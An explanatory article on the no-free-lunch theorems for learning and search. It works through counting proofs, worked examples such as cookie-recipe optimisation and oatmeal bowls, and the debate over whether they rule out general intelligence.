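# No-free-lunch theorems and whether a general optimiser is possible

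## What it means to optimise across all problems

The no-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about methods that search for good solutions and methods that learn from examples. David Wolpert published the main theorem on learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, the main theorem on search in 1997. Roughly speaking, all search methods have the same average performance over every possible problem, and so do all learning methods. A method that beats blind guessing on some problems therefore does correspondingly worse than guessing on the rest.

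Some people argue that the theorems rule out both general intelligence and superintelligence (an intelligence far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field). They reason that a general method is impossible because no method beats the others across all problems, and that general intelligence would be a general method and superintelligence a stronger one.

Judging that argument takes some vocabulary, and also a feel for how strange a collection "every possible problem" is.

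### Candidates, scores and evaluations

In 2017 a team at Google tried to improve the chocolate-chip cookie. *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert*, by Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues, describes how a computer program proposed recipes within set ranges, such as 150 to 500 grams of sugar and up to half a teaspoon of salt. Bakers made each recipe, volunteers rated it, and the program used all the ratings so far to propose the next recipes. The team ran 144 of these experiments, 90 in Pittsburgh and 54 in California.

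Each possible recipe is a candidate. An objective function is a rule that gives every candidate a score. Here the score is the rating that the tasters would give the recipe, including the many recipes that nobody baked. Each objective function defines one optimisation problem, so different tasters make a different problem even though the candidates stay the same. The program settled on cayenne pepper in Pittsburgh and on much less sugar in California, though the baking procedure also differed, so the tasters may not be the whole explanation.

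Nobody has a formula for how good a cookie tastes, so the program could only try recipes and see how they scored. This is black-box search, which means looking for a good candidate using only the scores of those already tried. *Open Source Vizier* (2022), which describes the public version of the tool behind the cookies, uses this strict definition, as does the theorem on search. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser one, in which the searcher lacks the formula but may know other things about the task. The difference matters in practice. In California, chefs edited some of the proposed recipes before baking, using knowledge of food that the past scores did not contain.

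The effort of a search is measured by the number of function evaluations it uses. Each evaluation finds the score of one candidate, as when a baker tests a recipe by baking and tasting it. Chen and colleagues describe the usual loop, in which the method picks a candidate, learns its score, adds the pair to its history and repeats until it has used up a fixed budget of evaluations. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, count evaluations the same way, except that evaluating a candidate again neither uses up the budget nor gains the method anything. They also ignore computing time, so a program that computes for a year between evaluations uses no more of its budget than one that picks its next candidate at random. The theorems compare all other methods with blind search, which picks untried candidates without regard to the scores so far.

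### How many problems there are

Wolpert and Macready assume that there are finitely many candidates and finitely many possible scores. This is a mild restriction, since a digital computer typically stores a number in 32 or 64 bits and so can represent only finitely many. With *n* candidates and *k* possible scores, there are *k* choices of score for each candidate, which makes *k*ⁿ different objective functions.

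The number of possible objective functions grows very quickly with the number of candidates. Suppose a cookie recipe consists of ten yes-or-no decisions (cayenne or not, dark chocolate or not). Ten bits then describe each recipe, so there are 1,024 candidates. If tasters only pass or fail a cookie, every score is 0 or 1. An objective function is then a table with 1,024 rows and a 0 or a 1 in each row, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such tables. This is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, whereas physicists usually estimate that the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most practical problems have far more than 1,024 candidates.

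Nearly all of these tables have no pattern. The standard measure of pattern is description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes an object. A table in which every recipe with dark chocolate passes and the others fail has a short description, because one line of code produces it. A table filled in by flipping a coin 1,024 times will almost certainly have no description much shorter than the table itself.

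Few tables have short descriptions. Programs are strings of bits, so there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs shorter than 1,000 bits, and each computes at most one of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables. Therefore, fewer than one table in 2²⁴, or about one in 17 million, has a description more than 24 bits shorter than its full 1,024 bits. Fewer than one in 2⁵¹² has a description less than half its length.

The count is the same in every programming language, but which tables it includes depends on the language. One could invent a language in which a single keystroke produces a particular jumble of 0s and 1s, which would make that jumble simple in that language. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, treat this as a serious difficulty, since it allows any preference to pass as a preference for simplicity. A table's shortest programs in two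 general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount, the size of a translator from one language to the other. That amount can easily be larger than a 1,024-bit table.

People usually work within a domain, a family of problems that share some structure, such as chess positions or protein shapes, rather than on problems drawn from the whole collection. Chen and colleagues test search methods in five domains: synthetic mathematical functions, machine-learning program settings, database tuning, computer chip layout, and molecule design. Each contains only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

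A prior assigns each possible problem a probability, based on how likely one thinks it is before any data come in. A baker who expects ratings to change gradually as the sugar goes up has a prior that favours smooth functions over jagged ones. The uniform prior gives each of the 2¹⁰²⁴ tables the same probability. The corresponding uniform average is a method's average performance over all possible functions, with each counted equally whether or not it ever comes up in practice.

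The uniform prior is closer to a firm belief that experience teaches nothing than to an open mind. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, illustrates this with a coin. Someone who thinks every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely must still put the chance of heads at one half after seeing a thousand heads in a row, because a thousand heads followed by a tail was exactly as probable at the outset as a thousand and one heads. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) uses the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing methods and says explicitly that he does not recommend it as a picture of the world.

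### Finding a good candidate and predicting unseen ones

An optimiser chooses which candidates to try and needs to find only one that is good. If the forty-first recipe it tries is delicious, it does not need to know how the others would taste. By contrast, a learner in the setting that Wolpert's theorem covers receives a fixed set of examples and must estimate the whole function. Given forty rated recipes, it has to predict the ratings of all the rest, including the bad ones, and gets no extra credit for identifying the best.

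Learning and optimisation both involve a step from scores already seen to scores not yet seen. Wolpert sets up both theorems so that only this step counts. A learner gets no credit for repeating the examples it received, and an optimiser gets none for retrying a candidate.

An example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows why the step fails under a uniform average. It uses functions whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. Given that one such function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, the problem is to predict where it sends 0.

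Sixteen inputs remain unobserved, each with 19 possible outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the three observations. Exactly 19¹⁵ of these send 0 to 0, exactly 19¹⁵ send it to 1, and so on up to 18. If all the functions count equally, each answer has a 1 in 19 chance of being right, the same as before the three observations. That includes 0, which almost everyone will answer on the guess that the function returns its input.

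An optimiser is no better off. Suppose it is searching for an input with a high output and has one evaluation left. Whichever untried input it picks, each output from 0 to 18 occurs in the same number of the remaining functions, so it can do no better than picking at random. With more evaluations left, the same would be true after each one, because each new observation rules out functions evenly and leaves every output equally common at the other untried inputs. Both theorems hold because, when every function counts equally, the outputs already observed carry no information about the rest.

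The reason people say 0 anyway is inductive bias, the assumptions by which a method prefers some answers to others that fit the data equally well. Ebtekar and colleagues set the obvious function, *f*(*x*) = *x*, beside a rival:

*f*(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19.

At 4, 8 and 11 one of the brackets is zero, so the rival matches all three observations. At 0 it gives 9. A method that favours straight lines will do well if the obvious function is the true one and badly if the rival is, and the reverse holds for a method that favours this particular cubic. Both functions fit the observations, so the observations give no reason to prefer either method. Any method that gives a definite answer at 0 therefore relies on an assumption that didn't come from the observations.

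### Three meanings of "general"

The no-free-lunch argument against general intelligence is valid only if "general" means the same thing in the theorems and in the conclusion. People who cite the theorems and people who reply to the argument have used the word in at least three ways.

| Meaning | What a method must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-average superiority | Beat blind search when every possible function counts equally | Winning on average over all 2¹⁰²⁴ pass-or-fail tables |
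| Broad competence | Do well across the wide range of problems the actual world poses | Learning to cook, drive and do accounts |
| Specialist parity | Match the best specialised method on every problem in a range | Equalling the best chess program at chess and the best protein program at proteins |

When François Chollet, who created the Keras neural-network library, wrote in 2017 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, he meant superiority averaged uniformly over all problems. He argued, as quoted by MIRI, that "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a related argument that any claim to learn "generally" presupposes a particular distribution of tasks, even if unstated. It argues that the claim is no longer universal once that distribution is specified.

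MIRI's reply to Chollet uses "general" to mean broadly competent. By this definition, the human brain solves a more general problem than the octopus brain does, because humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot, although nothing in human evolution involved the Moon. MIRI grants that a human would be helpless in a universe where the future had no compact relation to the past, but does not count this against the human because nobody lives in such a universe.

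Specialist parity is a harder test. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) apply something like it to people. They argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, because ordinary computers now play far better, so even the best human specialist is poor evidence that human intelligence is general. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem against any definition of general intelligence that covers everything computable. They also argue that, because energy is finite, a system that spreads its resources over many tasks will lose to one that concentrates on a few. This second argument does not depend on Wolpert and Macready's theorem.

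A method can have broad competence and still fall short of specialist parity. For example, Chen and colleagues tested an AI agent built on a language model against a set of numerical optimisers in five domains, giving each the same budget of evaluations. The agent beat the best of them in four domains. In the fifth, database tuning, it scored 0.525, against 0.660 for TuRBO, an optimiser made for problems with continuous variables. Five domains are a small sample of real-world problems, so this is at most modest evidence of broad competence. It has no bearing on uniform-average superiority, because the tasks that engineers and chemists care about are nothing like a uniform sample of all possible functions.

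The dispute over what the theorems imply for AI depends largely on which of these meanings is intended, and the participants do not always notice when they are using different ones. Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper with Goldfeder, has dismissed the idea of general intelligence outright. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but he argued that brains and current large AI models could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, and that under real limits humans handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

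## From Hume to the theorem for learning, 1739 to 1996

### Why learning needs an assumption

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies people in expecting the future to resemble the past. Someone who has eaten bread every day expects tomorrow's loaf to be nourishing too. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) presents Hume's argument as a dilemma. Logic cannot guarantee that the loaf will be nourishing, because a world where bread nourishes people until today and poisons them from tomorrow involves no contradiction. Experience cannot guarantee this either. Patterns have mostly continued so far, but treating that as evidence that they will keep doing so already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

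Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare the no-free-lunch theorems to the half of Hume's argument that concerns logic. The theorems limit what mathematics can prove about a learning method without assumptions about the world. They do not settle whether there are other good reasons to trust a method, a question that philosophers and computer scientists were still disputing in the 2020s.

In 1954 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that assuming the future will resemble the past is not enough to make a prediction. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If the first pattern continues, emeralds first examined after the date will be green, and if the second continues, they will be blue. The date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason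 to reject the term, because a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Description length similarly depends on the choice of language.

Treating similar cases alike also requires an assumption, as the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 in a result known as the ugly duckling theorem. Two swans and a duckling can form eight possible groups, including the empty one, and the theorem counts each group as a property that its members share. The two swans share two properties, because both belong to the pair of swans and to the group of all three birds. The duckling also shares two properties with each swan. With *n* birds, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so all pairs are equally similar unless someone decides that some properties matter more than others.

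Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist then at Rutgers University, brought the problem into machine learning in 1980. He considered a program that keeps every rule consistent with its examples and labels a new case only when a majority of those rules give it the same label. If every possible rule is allowed, the program can never label a new case. For each remaining rule that labels the case "yes", another labels it "no" and agrees with the first on every other case, so the rules always split evenly. Mitchell concluded that a program without inductive bias can only repeat the labels it has already seen.

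### Wolpert's theorem and its proof by counting

Mitchell's program fails because it has no bias toward any hypothesis, but some particular bias might still be best. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, ruled this out for the case where all tasks count equally. Schaffer scored a learner by how far its accuracy on unseen cases is above or below chance, so 70% on a yes-or-no task counts as plus 20 points and 40% as minus 10. Every learner's scores sum to zero over all possible tasks.

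Schaffer was building on work by Wolpert, who had already argued in 1992, in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, that pure reasoning cannot justify expecting a method that fits its training data to do well elsewhere. The full treatment came from Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. In its simplest form the theorem uses these definitions:

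- *X* is a finite set of inputs, and each input has one of finitely many labels.
- The target *f* gives the true label of every input.
- The training set *d* contains some of the inputs with their true labels.
- The hypothesis *h* is the learner's guess at the whole of *f*. A learning algorithm is any rule, with or without an element of chance, that turns a training set into a hypothesis.
- The off-training-set error is the share of the inputs outside *d* on which *h* and *f* disagree.

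By the theorem, every learning algorithm has the same off-training-set error when averaged over all possible targets, weighted equally. With two labels, this average is one half.

The proof for two labels needs only counting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe bowls of oatmeal as hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. That makes eight kinds of bowl, each either tasty (1) or not (0). Suppose a learner has tasted five kinds and must predict the other three. There are 2³ = 8 ways to fill in the missing labels, all consistent with what the learner has tasted. The table shows how many mistakes two guesses make in each case.

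| True labels of the three untasted bowls | Mistakes if the learner guesses 1, 1, 1 | Mistakes if the learner guesses 0, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

Both guesses make 12 mistakes in 24 predictions, an error of 50%. The other six possible guesses do the same, because each untasted bowl is 0 in four of the eight completions and 1 in the other four, so any prediction about it is wrong half the time. The five tasted bowls could have had any of 2⁵ = 32 patterns of labels. The learner may respond differently to each pattern, but its average error is 50% after every one, and therefore 50% over all 32 × 8 = 256 targets. The same argument works for any number of inputs, as long as at least one is unseen.

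The two guesses also have the same spread of results. Each is perfect in one completion, makes one mistake in three completions, makes two mistakes in another three, and is entirely wrong in the last. So someone who wants to avoid disasters has no more reason to prefer one learner over the other than someone who cares about the average does.

Feedback along the way does not help either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also consider someone who predicts each morning, for three days, whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing how the earlier days turned out. There are 128 possible prediction rules, including "expect more of the same" and "expect a change". Each is right every day in exactly one of the eight possible histories and wrong every day in exactly one other.

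The result depends on leaving the training cases out of the score. If all eight bowls counted, a learner that remembered the five it had tasted would be right about 81% of them on average (five for certain and half of the other three), while one that ignored its experience would be right about 50%. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, describes the off-training-set measure as a tool for separating memory from generalisation, and says it is neither the right nor the wrong way to score a learner. For large problems, the two measures often give nearly the same result. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the example of inputs with 40 yes-or-no features, all equally likely. With fewer than a million training examples, the expected errors on the two measures differ by less than about one part in a million, because a new case is almost never one of the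 training examples.

The result also depends on how one counts mistakes. Wolpert (1995) notes that it holds when every wrong answer is equally bad, but not for squared error, which penalises larger misses disproportionately. If the true value may be 0, 1 or 2 with equal weight, always guessing 1 gives an average squared error of 2/3, while always guessing 2 gives 5/3. This advantage comes from guessing the middle value and does not depend on the data. Wolpert also found that, even under squared error, an algorithm does no better on average than a randomised version of itself.

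### Does the uniform average matter?

Critics objected to the averaging almost immediately. In *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) accepted Schaffer's law as true but argued that summing over targets without weighting them by probability matters only in a uniformly random universe. Nothing can be learned in such a universe, so it is unsurprising that all learners perform equally.

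Wolpert answered by averaging again, this time over priors. Suppose the world has some non-uniform prior over targets, but nobody knows which. Then, loosely speaking, there are as many priors under which algorithm A beats algorithm B as the other way round. On this view, anyone who uses an algorithm has to show that the true prior suits it.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that weighting all priors equally needs a justification just as much as weighting all targets equally did. They think Wolpert has to provide it, and that it is not even clear what it would mean for the universe to have an objective probability distribution over learning tasks. This seems right as an objection to calling all algorithms equivalent. It does not answer Wolpert's narrower point that observing that the world is not uniform gives no reason to choose any particular algorithm unless one also says in what way it is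 not uniform.

### Choosing the model with the worst score

Cross-validation is a standard way to choose between models. It trains each model on part of the data, scores it on the part held back, repeats this with different parts held back, and keeps the model with the best score. Wolpert pointed out that keeping the model with the worst score, a procedure known as anti-cross-validation, does just as well on a uniform average.

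This holds even though the scores come from cases that the models had not seen, because those held-back cases still belong to the training set. Cross-validation and anti-cross-validation, each combined with the models it chooses between, are both rules for turning a training set into predictions, so the counting argument applies to both.

Two simple models, which Wolpert uses for a related purpose, illustrate this. The majority model predicts whichever label was more common in its data, and the anti-majority model predicts the rarer one. Suppose that four of the five tasted bowls were good and one was bad. When each bowl is held back in turn, the majority model predicts the four good ones correctly and misses the bad one, scoring 4 out of 5. The anti-majority model scores 1 out of 5. Cross-validation therefore picks the majority model and predicts that all three untasted bowls are good, while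 anti-cross-validation predicts that all three are bad. Cross-validation wins in the four of the eight completions where most of the untasted bowls are good, and loses in the four where most are bad.

Zhu and Rohwer (1996), in *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation*, used numerical examples to show that the rule that no method suits every prior also applies to cross-validation, which many researchers had considered an exception.

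Yet learning theory has guarantees that seem to contradict the corollary. Suppose someone has 1,000 fixed classifiers and picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on 10,000 randomly drawn examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald derive a standard bound showing that its expected error on new cases from the same source exceeds that of the best classifier in the collection by at most √(ln 1,000 / 20,000), or about 2 percentage points. This holds for every target. By the same reasoning, picking the classifier with the most mistakes gives an expected error within 2 points of the worst. In a simple form of cross-validation, the held-back data serve as the 10,000 examples.

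Both results are true because, under the uniform average, the classifiers have almost the same error. When the possible inputs vastly outnumber the examples, the classifiers in a fixed collection of 1,000 will nearly always all have errors close to 50%, so the best and the worst are about equally useless. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that if the worst-scoring choice beats chance on a single target and the best-scoring choice falls below chance, every classifier in the collection must have an error within about 2 percentage points of 50% on that target.

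So a person who picks the best-scoring model loses very little where the models are useless and may gain a great deal where some are good. This is a reason to prefer cross-validation to its opposite, though it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. It also doesn't show whether the collection contains a good model.

The guarantee is that a classifier's error on the training examples will usually be close to its true error. This is easily confused with the claim that a classifier with low error on the examples probably has low true error. Wolpert showed that the second claim does not follow from the first, even for a large training set and a small collection of models. If nearly every classifier is useless, one that does very well on the examples most likely did so by chance.

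### A task on which each learner fails

Textbooks of learning theory often use "no-free-lunch theorem" for a different result. In *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David prove that every learner fails on some task on which another learner succeeds. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, restate the result for a training set no larger than half the number of possible inputs. In that case, every learning algorithm has some target and input distribution for which its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

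Here the error covers all inputs, seen and unseen. Training sets almost always meet the size condition in practice. For example, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, and nobody will ever label half of them.

The proof starts from the same count as before. Suppose a learner tastes four bowls, each drawn at random from the eight kinds. At least four kinds remain untasted, and averaged over all 256 targets, the learner is wrong about half of those. Its average error across all eight kinds is therefore at least 2 in 8, or 1/4. On at least one target, its expected error must be at least as high as this average, and so at least 1/4.

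The figures of 1/8 and 1/7 follow from arithmetic. If the error reached 1/8 with a probability below 1/7, the expected error would be less than 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4, which contradicts the previous step. The learner that succeeds can be one that always outputs the right answer for this target, whatever data it sees. That success is trivial, but a learner that chooses from a short list of hypotheses including the right one would also do well, given enough examples.

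The proof uses an average over targets, but the conclusion does not depend on one. The theorem shows that each learner has a bad task, but does not show how common such tasks are or how the learners compare overall. One learner could beat another on almost every task anyone cares about, and the theorem would still hold for both. Wolpert's theorem has the stronger conclusion that all learners tie, but it requires the assumption that all targets count equally.

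Results by the philosopher Gordon Belot show how much the two claims differ. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Belot studied methods for predicting endless sequences of 0s and 1s and found that for every method there is another that succeeds on all the same sequences and some others. Some methods are therefore strictly better than others, but none is best. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take the lasting lesson of the no-free-lunch results to be the weaker claim that no method that works from data alone does well in every case where at least one such method does.

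Suzuki and Wang ask what happens when some inputs are much more common than others, as in most real data. They measure the spread of the inputs with Rényi entropy, whose exponential acts as an effective number of inputs. If a million inputs are possible but a hundred make up nearly all cases, the effective number can be far below a million. They prove that a learner given at most half as many examples as the allowed effective number still fails on some task. They also prove that a training set somewhat larger than the effective number keeps a learner's error on new cases close to its error on the training data. The textbook theorem is therefore much less restrictive when the inputs are concentrated, as long as the learner can fit its training data.

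### What unlimited data changes

Some methods look much like the universal learner that these theorems exclude. The nearest-neighbour method labels a new case by a majority vote among the *k* most similar examples. In 1977 the statistician Charles Stone proved that if *k* grows with the number of examples, but more slowly, the method's error approaches the lowest that any method could achieve. This holds for every target and every distribution of inputs, provided that each input is a fixed-length list of numbers. Statisticians call this property universal consistency.

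Under the textbook theorem, for any fixed number of examples there is a task on which the learner does badly. Consistency is compatible with this because it concerns a fixed task as the number of examples grows without limit. A task on which the nearest-neighbour method does badly with a thousand examples may be easy for it with a million, but there are other tasks on which it does badly with a million.

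For the same reason, consistency does not limit how many examples a learner may need to reach a given error. Luc Devroye proved in 1982 that, for any learner and any number of examples, there are tasks with a perfect answer on which the learner's error is arbitrarily close to that of a coin toss. Later versions show that no rate of improvement can be guaranteed, because for any rate at which the error might fall to zero, however slow, each learner has some task on which its error falls more slowly.

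Wolpert's theorem is compatible with convergence for the simpler reason that it concerns finite sets of inputs, and a learner with unlimited data eventually sees all of them. Suppose a bowl of oatmeal had 20 yes-or-no features, which makes 1,048,576 kinds. After tasting half of them, a learner that only memorises has an average error of 25% over all kinds. Its error on the untasted kinds stays at 50% until none are left.

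How fast a learner improves therefore depends on the task. Suzuki and Wang give a bound on the gap between training error and true error. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, cutting this bound tenfold takes about 100 times as much data if the probabilities of the inputs, ranked from most to least common, fall off exponentially. It takes about 10,000 times as much if they fall off with the square of the rank, and even more if they fall off more slowly. Usually nobody can tell in advance which case applies because, as Suzuki and Wang acknowledge, estimating the entropy reliably takes at least as much data as is enough for learning to succeed.

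## The theorem for optimisation, 1995 to 1997

Unlike a learner, a search method can use every score so far to decide where to look next. In February 1995, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, Wolpert and Macready proved that this freedom gives cleverer methods no advantage when every objective function counts equally. They developed the result further in their 1997 journal paper.

Wolpert and Macready were responding to the popularity of methods that need almost no information about a problem. A hill climber scores the neighbours of its current candidate, moves to the best one and repeats. Simulated annealing also makes small changes, but it sometimes accepts a worse candidate, less often as the search goes on, much as atoms settle while a metal cools. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, usually written as strings of bits. It makes new ones by splicing together high-scoring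 strings (crossover) and occasionally flipping a bit (mutation). Because these methods use only scores, the same program can plan delivery routes or design an aircraft wing.

Researchers often compared such methods as if one version might be best in general. In *On the Futility of Blind Search*, a 1996 response to the theorem, Culberson recalls many early conference papers arguing that one kind of crossover beats another, or that crossover matters more than mutation. The evidence was often a general theoretical argument and a few test problems.

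### The theorem and its proof

The theorem uses the finite setting described earlier, with *n* candidates and *k* possible scores, and three more definitions:

- A sample is the record, in order, of the *m* different candidates tried so far and their scores.
- An algorithm is a rule that takes any sample, including the empty one, and picks an untried candidate.
- A performance measure is any quantity that depends only on the scores in the sample, such as the highest one.

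This definition of an algorithm is very broad. It includes any table that lists every possible sample and gives the candidate to try next for each. Genetic algorithms and simulated annealing qualify if their repeat visits are ignored. Branch and bound does not, because it uses more than the scores of complete candidates. It also discards unfinished ones, such as a delivery route that is already too long after six stops.

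Let *s* be any sequence of *m* scores, and let P(*s* | *f*, *m*, *a*) be the probability that algorithm *a* sees exactly that sequence in its first *m* evaluations of the function *f*. Theorem 1 is that, for any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂,

∑ P(*s* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = ∑ P(*s* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where both sums run over all *k*ⁿ objective functions.

If an algorithm makes no random choices, each probability is 1 or 0, and the sum is the number of functions on which the algorithm produces *s*. That number is *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ for every algorithm and every sequence of scores, so all algorithms have the same average on any performance measure and the same spread of good and bad results.

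The proof is by induction. It establishes the count for one evaluation, then shows that if the count is right after *m* evaluations, it is also right after *m* + 1.

Before its first evaluation the algorithm has seen no scores, so it starts with the same candidate on every function. For each possible score, exactly *k*ⁿ⁻¹ functions give that candidate that score, because each of the other *n* − 1 candidates can have any of the *k* scores. This number is the same whichever candidate the algorithm starts with.

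Now suppose that exactly *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions produce the sequence *s* in the first *m* evaluations. Since the algorithm received the same scores at every step, it tried the same *m* candidates on all of these functions and will try the same new one next. The functions agree on the candidates already tried, and together they include every possible way of scoring the rest. So they divide evenly among the *k* possible scores of the new candidate, with *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ functions for each. This is the required count for *m* + 1 evaluations, and again it does not depend on which untried candidate the algorithm picked.

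A randomised algorithm becomes deterministic once its random numbers are fixed. The count holds for every choice of those numbers, so the theorem covers randomised algorithms too.

Wolpert and Macready's own proof takes the same steps using a long chain of conditional probabilities. In the lecture slides *No Free Lunch*, Toussaint (2024) calls their proof overly complicated and the theorem "almost trivial", and says the non-trivial part is interpreting it.

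### Three candidates and eight functions

Suppose there are three candidates and each scores 0 or 1, which gives 2³ = 8 possible functions. The goal is to find a 1 within two evaluations. A fixed method always tries candidate 1 and then candidate 2. An adaptive method starts with candidate 2, then tries candidate 1 if candidate 2 scored 1 and candidate 3 if it scored 0.

| Scores of candidates 1, 2 and 3 | Fixed method sees | Adaptive method sees |
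|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Functions on which it finds a 1 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Each method produces each of the four possible sequences on exactly two functions, which matches the formula (2³⁻² = 2). The fixed method misses the 1 when only candidate 3 has it, while the adaptive method misses it when only candidate 1 does. There are twelve deterministic ways to make two evaluations here, and each one succeeds on six functions.

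For larger problems, suppose a fraction *q* of the possible scores are good enough. Every algorithm then fails to find one in *m* evaluations on a fraction (1 − *q*)ᵐ of the functions. In the example, this fraction is (1/2)² = 1/4. If only the top 1% of scores are good enough, every algorithm fails on about 37% of functions after 100 evaluations and on about 1% after 459, however many candidates there are.

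Finding the single best candidate is much harder. Culberson considers functions that give every string of bits a different score. Any algorithm finds the best string on a fraction of these functions equal to the number of strings it evaluates divided by the total number of strings. With 30-bit strings and a million evaluations, that is about 0.09%.

Wolpert and Macready suggest using the first of these formulas as a minimum standard. If a method's best score improves no faster than the formula predicts, it is doing no better than expected on a randomly chosen function. They also offer a benchmark that accounts for the scores in the actual problem. On any one function, the share of all possible algorithms that fail to reach a given score within *m* evaluations equals the chance that blind search fails to reach it. A method that does worse than blind search's median result therefore does worse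 than over half of all algorithms.

### Why climbing ties with descending

A seemingly absurd consequence is that a hill climber looking for a maximum does no better, averaged uniformly over all objective functions, than a hill descender, which always moves to its worst neighbour.

Suppose five candidates are in a row, and the search has scored the middle three as 3, 5 and 7. The climber next tries the candidate beyond the 7, and the descender tries the one beyond the 3. For every function that scores the climber's candidate 9 and the descender's 1, there is another with the same middle scores and those two swapped. The same is true of any other pair of scores, so neither method has an advantage.

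The 7 also counts for both methods, because the sample includes every candidate a method has scored, even those it moved away from. The descender therefore keeps the good candidates it passes on its way down.

The hill climber would be expected to do better if smooth functions had more weight, because rising scores on those functions tend to keep rising.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem relies on five conditions:

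- There are finitely many candidates and scores.
- Trying a candidate again costs nothing and gains nothing.
- Performance depends only on the scores in the sample.
- Computing time is free.
- Every function counts equally.

Most search methods in use break the condition about repeats by revisiting candidates, partly because checking each new candidate against a long record takes time. Radcliffe and Surry, in *Fundamental Limitations on Search Algorithms* (1995), thought that Wolpert and Macready had treated repeats as only a technicality. Someone who draws 1,000 times at random from 1,000 candidates, allowing repeats, will see only about 632 of them, while someone who keeps a list to avoid repeats will see all 1,000.

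If repeated evaluations are counted, avoiding them improves a search on average over all functions, even with no knowledge of the problem. Radcliffe and Surry give the example of barring duplicates from the population of a genetic algorithm. At best, this makes a method perform as well as one that never repeats, and checking for repeats takes extra computation.

Users of genetic algorithms sometimes measure performance by the average score of the current generation rather than the best score so far. Wolpert and Macready point out that the theorem does not cover this measure, because it does not meet the condition on performance. A method that brings back good earlier candidates will have a better current generation than one that brings back bad ones, even if neither has found anything new.

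The uniform average is the most controversial condition, but the proof also works if each candidate's score is drawn independently from the same distribution. If each score has a 90% chance of being 1, for example, functions with many 1s get more weight, but the scores already seen still carry no information about the others. Later work established exactly which sets of functions and which priors make all algorithms tie.

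### Performance as a match with the problems

When some functions are more likely than others, Wolpert and Macready describe performance with a formula. Let *p*(*f*) be the prior probability of each function, and let *v*(*f*) be the probability that an algorithm achieves some chosen result on that function. The overall probability of the result is

P(result) = ∑ *v*(*f*) *p*(*f*).

This is the inner product of *v* and *p*, where *v* contains all the information about the algorithm and *p* all the information about the problems.

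Each entry of *v* is 1 if the method finds a 1 in two evaluations and 0 if it does not, with the eight functions in the order of the table. The fixed method has *v* = (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the adaptive method has *v* = (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1). With a uniform prior, both succeed with probability 6/8. Someone might instead know that exactly one candidate scores 1, and that it is candidate 1 with probability 0.3, candidate 2 with probability 0.1 and candidate 3 with probability 0.6. With this prior, the fixed method succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and the adaptive method with probability 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. A method designed for this prior would try candidates 3 and 1, and succeed with probability 0.9.

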